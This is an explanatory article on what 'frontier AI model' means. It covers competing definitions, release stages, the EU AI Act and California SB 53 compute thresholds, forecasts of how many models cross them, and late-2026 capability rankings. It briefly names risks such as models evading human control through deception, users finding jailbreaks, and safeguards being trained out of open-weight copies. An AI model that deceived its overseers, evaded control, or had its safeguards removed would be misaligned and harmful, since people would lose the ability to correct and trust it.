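# Frontier AI models: what the term means, who builds them, and who can use them

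## What "frontier" means and the ways a model reaches its users

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include the leading models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The phrase came into policy debate in 2023, and legislators, companies and researchers have since used it for the small group of models they think need the closest monitoring. They disagree about which models belong in that group. Some compare a model with its rivals, while others consider the harm it could do or the amount of computation used to build it, so a model can meet one definition but not another. Access to frontier models also varies. A developer can keep a model in-house, offer it to a few chosen customers, sell it to the public or post it online for download.

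### Basic terms

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, translating it, repairing a computer program and answering questions about a photograph, while a narrow system does only one kind. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as examples of powerful systems too narrow to count as frontier AI. Many researchers call general-purpose models "foundation models" because companies build other products on them.

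Most of these models are large language models, which developers train in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in a vast body of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. Parameters, also called weights, are the internal numbers that determine the model's answers. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of material, and it learns to follow instructions and decline some requests.

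Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second, they would need about 400 million years to complete 10²⁶ operations, a figure that recurs in American rules and proposals. Compute matters because, as the UK government explained in its paper, models improve at predicting text in a regular way as developers add compute and data, and models that predict text better tend to be better at other tasks. This regularity holds for averages, and it is much harder to forecast which particular abilities a larger model will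 gain.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, marked in an agreed way so that models' scores can be compared. Strictly, "state of the art" means the best score so far on one benchmark, while "frontier" describes a group of models at or near the top across many. A frontier model therefore may not have the best score on any of them. A protein-folding program can be state of the art in its field without being a frontier model in the usual sense. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and some official definitions use "state of the art" for the leading general models as a group.

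### From dangerous models to leading models

Much of the policy use of "frontier" goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper quotes an earlier definition, under which a frontier model is close to or above the average of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to put the public at serious risk, for instance by letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, or by evading human control through deception.

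Anderljung and colleagues chose "could" because they wanted developers to assess risks before anyone knows what a new model can do. A definition limited to proven danger would have applied too late. They also thought that no model in use in mid-2023 was yet as dangerous as the ones they had in mind. On a strict reading, then, none of those models was a frontier model, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be.

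That left the problem of identifying such models beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues considered a compute threshold of, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, which they estimated would mean spending roughly $100 million or more on compute alone. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and the EU and California later wrote compute thresholds into their laws. But algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model over time. The researchers also considered comparing each new model with the most capable ones already shown to be safe, and regulating only what goes beyond them. But a new model trained with less compute may still be riskier if it has a better algorithm or better data. They found none of the options fully satisfying. They also expected the threshold to move for reasons outside the models, because if society learns to defend itself against some ability,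 models that have it may no longer belong in the category.

The industry almost immediately dropped danger from its definition. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large-scale models that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition stops applying to a model once it is released, because it is then one of the existing models. The founders presumably had upcoming models in mind.

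The British government loosened the standard for its summit later that year. Its paper covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", so a model now only had to equal the leaders to count. The paper named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The voluntary commitments that sixteen companies accepted around the Seoul summit of May 2024 used almost the same wording. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of their text.

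Danger reappeared at Seoul in the companies' promises, but not in the definition of "frontier". The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Besides founders of the Forum, the signatories included Samsung Electronics, the Korean internet company Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The commitments apply only to frontier models and systems, so on a literal reading, a signatory whose best model trailed the leaders had promised nothing about that model.

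### How far behind the leaders a model may be

"Match or exceed" is a hard test for whoever comes second. Two later definitions allow a margin, and both measure it in time.

The first definition comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which has replaced the wording it used at launch. Its *Our mission* now defines a frontier model, for purposes of membership, as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. To apply the test on a given day, one finds the best model that has been in wide use for at least a year and checks whether the model in question does better. The Forum deliberately made this definition wider than the current state of the art to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work.

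*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a wide range of general benchmarks. A system is a model plus the software around it, such as tools for searching the web or running programs. The paper describes its definition as similar to the Forum's, with the inclusion of systems as the main difference. The Forum also counts the year from the day a model goes into wide use, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts from the day the state of the art reaches a given level. The two methods give different answers if a developer restricts the best model to a small group for many months and that model counts towards the state of the art.

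| Source of the definition | A general-purpose model is frontier if it | The same model, unchanged, drops out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and partners, 2023 | exceeds the most advanced existing models | when another model equals it |
| UK government, 2023, and the Seoul commitments, 2024 | matches or exceeds the most advanced models | when better models become the standard |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | beats every other model in wide use for at least 12 months | when a better model has been in wide use for 12 months |
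| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | is at most a year behind the state of the art | a year after the state of the art passes it |

On 15 May 2026, Sexton published a list of seven frontier models that included Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had introduced on 16 April. Sexton also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their latest models to selected organisations because those models were so effective at cyber attack and defence. If that was the reason, Anthropic's restricted model presumably outclassed Opus 4.7, at least in that field. In that case, Opus 4.7 was not a frontier model under the Forum's launch wording. It was one under the Seoul wording only if "the most advanced models" means those on open sale, which the text does not specify. Opus 4.7 clearly qualified under the Forum's present test, because models already in wide use by 15 May 2025 set the bar on that day, and a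 restricted model could not raise it.

A model can also leave the frontier without changing. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gave four examples of models at or near the frontier in August 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. None of them is on Sexton's list from 21 months later. Meta had published the Llama model's parameters for download, so a copy saved in August 2024 still has the same parameters and answers as well as it did then. It left the frontier because competing models improved. Leaving the frontier therefore doesn't make a model safer, since it can still give a wrongdoer all the help it could before.

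A one-year margin also includes more models when progress is fast, because they only have to beat last year's best model, which is then far below this year's. When progress slows, the gap between the two is small and very few models qualify, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that their definition could miss a specialised system that is dangerous in one area but scores poorly on general benchmarks.

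The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI more loosely, by capability "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute", and includes models at the forefront of specialised fields. A successor to AlphaFold could therefore qualify, whereas the 2023 British paper excluded such systems. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and robots built on leading models could also qualify. Whether a model counts as frontier also depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, so connecting it to new equipment might make it qualify.

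There are good reasons to distrust a fixed compute figure. Early rules focused mainly on pre-training, and Brundage and colleagues point out that two other uses of computing power have since grown in importance: reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, and the extra computation a model performs while working on an answer. But they concede that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. The Conference's definition contains no number or named test, so a developer could not tell from it alone whether a planned model would be covered.

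### The charge of jargon

Some critics distrust the word "frontier". A US executive order of June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models" with a classified test. Just Security's critique of the order, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, dismisses the phrase as "a bit of tech jargon with its own sketchy origin story". The history lends this some support. The 2023 paper on frontier regulation listed contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and in the same month those companies joined Anthropic in founding the Frontier Model Forum. Confino's report for Fortune, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members ...* (2023), suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum says that it does not lobby.

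The label is also flattering, because a company that says its product needs special rules implies that the product is among the most powerful in the world. Buyers cannot judge whether they need a model by whether it is at the frontier. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, argue that an organisation should first define what the task requires, then ask whether it needs AI at all, and only then choose the smallest model that will do the job.

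The legal reply to the critics is that any rule that treats the most advanced models differently has to identify them somehow. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that officials cannot enforce such a rule, and companies cannot follow it, unless both can tell which products it covers. If the scope is vague, cautious firms spend money complying with rules that do not apply to them, and others break the law without meaning to. Other terms can replace "frontier". President Biden's 2023 executive order used "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", for a broadly similar group.

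This addresses the complaint about the word but only part of the complaint about its origin. Lawmakers need a category, but that does not mean the companies in it should help to define it. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that rules which rely on private-sector expertise may favour the industry.

### From the company's own staff to anyone with a computer

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It released a small version in February, with an announcement that, according to Barrett and colleagues, described several kinds of potential misuse. It released larger versions over the next months and the full model in November.

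Developers now have more ways to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a model's assessed risk should determine how widely it is deployed, from not at all to without restriction. The stages in between can be ordered roughly from the fewest users to the most. A developer can skip stages, stop at any of them, or keep different versions of one model at different stages.

**Internal deployment** means that a company uses a model it built, before or without releasing it to outsiders. Employees might use it to write software or to help with research on its successor. The company can switch the model off at any time without affecting customers. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, and, as Brundage and colleagues observe, testing a company's public products reveals little about systems it deploys only internally. An internal version may also have weaker safeguards (the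 training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests).

**Trusted access** opens a model, or some of its abilities, to vetted organisations or people but not to other customers. The restricted cyber models of spring 2026 are an example. Sexton explains that the developers chose the recipients so that they could repair security flaws sooner. Some customers may receive a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, because a security team testing its own network has good reason to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse. The model normally stays on computers that the developer or its cloud supplier controls, so the developer can cut off a recipient. Under the American order of June 2026, developers and the government would choose "trusted partners" together. Just Security complains that the order neither defines the term nor limits how long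 these partners may keep their privileged access.

A **limited preview** is a temporary release to a small group before the model goes on general sale. It can look just like trusted access from outside, but a preview is meant to lead to a wider release, while trusted access may be permanent. Companies do not use the labels consistently, and a model with "preview" in its name may never be released to the public. The developer can end or extend a preview as it chooses, so a preview is a poor choice for customers to build their own products on.

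**General availability** begins when any customer in a supported country can use the model on standard terms, free or paid. People use it through a chatbot or an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer keeps the model itself, so it can suspend an account, retire a model or leave a country. A government can also force it to withdraw access through an export control, a rule on which foreign countries or persons may receive a technology. Withdrawal does not undo earlier use. By then, many people may have searched for jailbreaks, ways to make a model answer requests that its safeguards are meant to block. Users also keep the answers they have received, and a competitor may have used a large number of them for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

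With **open weights**, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine, and anyone with a copy can train it further to remove its safeguards. Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers who publish weights will "in effect be unable to shut down or decommission" the systems that others build with them. They recommend that such developers release a model in stages before publishing its weights, while they can still withdraw it. Their warning also applies to a company whose weights leak, even if it intended the model only for its own staff.

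## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: frontier models defined by training compute

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which developers must follow their rules for the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets it ten times higher, at 10²⁶. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that these rules should not cover it, and the regulator can add models that fall below the threshold. In California, training compute alone determines whether a general-purpose model is a frontier model.

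### The EU's presumption

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Such a model must first be general-purpose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, give a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Some models meet these criteria but are not general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is excluded because it does one job.

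The model must also have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The British government used the same relative wording in 2023. The Commission expects the required level of capability to rise as the best models improve.

That test would be hard for a company to apply to an unfinished model, so Article 51 adds a compute threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's online text of the provision, *Article 51*, still had the same threshold as of 27 July 2026.

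The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The Commission may therefore receive a notice before there is a model to examine. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting the compute it uses, because later training can still take the model over the threshold.

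When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. One way is to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

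The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The word "impact" broadens this power, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks from a model's reach in the European market. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but it must give new reasons.

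Article 51 also lets the Commission change the figure through a delegated act when better algorithms or hardware have made it outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. They also lose the Act's open-source exemption from some transparency duties. These obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Those powers include obtaining access to a model for evaluation and fining a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini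 (2026). The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these obligations, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's fixed line

*California SB 53* (2025), the statute as archived by AGORA, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Because the total includes integer operations, a developer cannot get below the threshold by switching to a different number format.

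The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the combined total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, this excludes a start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute. In the EU, a company that modifies another's model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

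California has a second tier for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions on them. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes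 or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Effect of crossing it | the law presumes high-impact capabilities | the model is a frontier model |
| Developer's right to contest | yes, with its notification | none |
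| General-purpose models below the line | the Commission can designate them | no frontier duties |
| Who can change the figure | the Commission | the Legislature |
| Role of company revenue | none in the compute test | extra duties above $500 million |

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They also required the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, though it can only recommend a new figure, not set one. The department collected public comments until the end of May 2026 and must send the Legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify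 the answer.

Other American lawmakers have adopted California's definition. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar compute threshold, a floor of $100 million in compute costs, and a provision covering distilled models. The state's March 2026 amendments replaced the cost floor and the distillation provision with California's language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a critique for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, and Maldonado counts it with the California and New York laws as one of three state statutes on such models. The Great American AI Act, which Maldonado describes as a bipartisan House draft, would bring the definition into federal law.

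### How a developer works out the total

A short formula gives a good approximation for an ordinary large language model:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

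For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model's training compute is well above the EU threshold but just over a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of about this size. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 400-billion-parameter model would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

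For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. Part of the network in these models consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If a model has a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. Using the full trillion in the calculation would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 25 times too high and above the EU threshold.

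A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission gives the example of a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100s. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same rate, a developer would need more than five million chip-hours to reach the EU threshold and more than fifty million to reach California's.

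These calculations are simple for a single training run, but the legal total also includes other computation. In the EU, a developer must generally count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which it distilled this one. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may be slightly over the threshold.

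### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but cannot rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number today is almost certainly higher. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, a figure Epoch labels speculative.

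Many of the other figures are uncertain too, because developers often do not publish the details of their training. When they don't, Epoch may infer a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put many of the 33 models on the other side of the EU threshold. Counts also depend on how a single model is defined. Epoch does not count fine-tuned versions separately, and the Commission likewise treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model.

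*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed published forecast. It assumes that the total computing power available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the historical rate, 6.3, and another researcher's forecast, 3.4, with the forecast given three times the weight. The paper also assumes that 40 percent of the total will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

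They divided the training compute among models using the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when the largest models took most of it. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run accounted for about 90 percent of the total. They also had to guess what share of each year's training compute the largest run would use, and let this vary between 5 and 50 percent. The table gives the median results of 1,000 simulation runs, with the range that held 90 percent of the runs in brackets.

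| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column looks steadier partly because it counts only new models, while the other two are cumulative. But even counting only new models, the medians imply roughly 48 above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, up from 32 in 2026, while the number near the largest run hardly changes.

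Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual figure fell within their 90 percent ranges. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they claim, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. Some of their assumptions rest on only about six yearly figures. Their data also come from Epoch's list of notable models, which omits many lesser ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

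*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure would be about 10 if investment stalled and about 80 if it boomed. The central estimate for 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, but the two forecasts are not fully independent because they draw on the same database.

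The number of regulated models could differ from either forecast, because some models above the compute threshold are available only in China, and a company that modifies a large model may take on duties of its own. Still, a regulator that planned for a handful of models should expect dozens.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Maldonado argues that there is "no strong technical basis" for these definitions. The Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶ in its 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado first objects that the threshold will soon cover far more models than intended, and that developers of harmless models will have to pay for audits and reports. The forecasts support the prediction that it will cover far more models, but the cost to developers depends on the law. A small company that crosses California's threshold mainly has to publish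 basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. A company that crosses the EU's lower threshold has all the systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise.

The opposite complaint is that dangerous models will stay below the threshold, because better training methods produce equally capable models with less compute. The American company Inflection AI reported using 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2, and said it trained the successor, Inflection-2.5, with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute. If both figures are right, Inflection-2.5 is below the EU threshold even though it is better than Inflection-2, which is exactly at it. Epoch doubted that so little compute had been enough for Inflection-2.5, and recorded 10²⁵ FLOP for both models.

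Distillation makes the gap wider. A company that owns the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could use it to write a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter per token needed for prediction, so this would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens, including the new text, would use another 6 × 10²³. Under the Commission's rules, the small model's total would be 1.4 × 10²⁴, about a seventh of the EU threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the large model wouldn't count, although much of the small model's ability may have come from it. New York's original bill included language meant to cover such cases, but the amended Act does not.

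Maldonado also points to the computation that reasoning models perform while working on an answer, which neither law counts. A developer can improve such a model's results without further training by giving it more time per question. Epoch therefore did not try to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores.

No single compute threshold can resolve both main complaints, because legislators would have to raise it to exempt harmless models and lower it to catch efficient or distilled ones.

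Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that they are crude. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. Epoch's benchmark exercise suggests that training compute is linked to ability, though loosely. Kumar and Manning, citing earlier work, describe compute thresholds as an effective "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination.

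This is a good argument for the EU's law, which uses compute only as a first filter. The Commission can exempt a large but mediocre model and designate a small but powerful one. The power to designate is weaker in practice, since developers of small models have no duty to notify the Commission, which has to find such models itself. The argument is less convincing for California and the states that followed it, because their laws have no further test of the model. California can defend this as a cautious start with light duties, but its method misses any dangerous model below the compute threshold.

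Compute is also easier to measure from inside the company than from outside. If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can make only rough estimates, as Epoch's wide margins show. A regulator that can demand records, as the Commission now can, is able to check a developer's figure, but members of the public usually cannot.

### Other ways to draw the line

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to define frontier models by the abilities that make them dangerous instead of by compute, and to update the definition regularly. This test could cover the distilled model in the example above and exempt a large model that turned out to have weak abilities. But a developer would not know at the start of training whether the law applied, because there would be no model to test yet. The result can also depend on which tools the testers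 give the model and how hard they try. The AI Act already permits classification by benchmarks, but the Commission had not yet specified which ones when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, and compute remained the main automatic trigger.

A regulator could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Grok-3 was the largest model on Epoch's list, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, six meet it. This approach would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. But a model doesn't become safer when it falls out of the category, and a single enormous run could free every other developer from its obligations. As Kumar and Manning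 note, the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the leaders. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

Other rules depend on a company's revenue in the previous year, which appears in ordinary accounts and is known before training starts. A revenue test also spares small firms the cost of a full safety programme. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and still avoid California's upper tier. The rule on affiliates closes part of this gap by requiring a small laboratory controlled by a large corporation to add the corporation's revenue to its own.

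A spending threshold, like the $100 million floor in New York's original bill, would cover the well-funded start-up. It would also adjust somewhat as chips improve, since the same money would buy more computation. However, it would lead to accounting disputes, such as how to price chips a company already owns, and it would miss a cheap distilled model just as a compute threshold does. California avoids some of these problems by using revenue only to decide how much a frontier developer must do. A company must first meet the compute threshold, so one with $10 billion in revenue whose best model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train has no duties as a frontier developer.

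## The strongest public models of late 2026 and who makes them

Customers and researchers use tests to compare models, because a compute threshold only separates large training runs from small ones and can't show which model is best. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 family lead most of the general tests. Their order varies by test, and the number of other companies at the frontier depends on both the test and the definition of "frontier".

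### Three launches in ten days

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that both were available that day to several classes of ChatGPT subscriber and to developers through the API. Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and it soon replaced the older Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026).

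Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 leads it with 65 points (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62, calculated from its five-point lead over its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

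These gaps are small, and the lead changes quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, topped the index on 28 October and lost first place within two weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google was offering it only to selected users at the time. The top-scoring model, Fable 5.2, took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, while Neon took about 21 minutes and $6.44.

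The other widely used composite is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stood at 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Both indices cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

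### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can rank models only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method behind the ECI, which combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

The method gives each model a single number for capability, C, much as chess players have a rating. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects them. For a benchmark on which guessing earns nothing, it looks like this:

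expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 154 should score about 23 percent, a model at 169 about 86 percent, and a model at 174 about 94 percent. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, all three would score above 99 percent, so their scores would be almost no help in ranking them.

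In practice the researchers start from the scores and look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. Two models can therefore receive comparable numbers even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on. Ho and colleagues combined results from around 40 benchmarks and about 200 models this way, without running any new evaluations.

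An overall index score is convenient, but it assumes that one number can describe a model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking, which put GPT-6 Astra ahead, would have misled a buyer who wanted a model for programming.

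The scores are also estimates. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, a score of 156 with a range of 153 to 164, which is wider than the gap between most neighbouring models. Scores can also change after publication. GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 by late October. In November Epoch adopted a Bayesian method that estimates the probability that one model is better than another. By this method, GPT-6 Astra had a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, although both had scored 169 in October. It had a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which had been three points behind.

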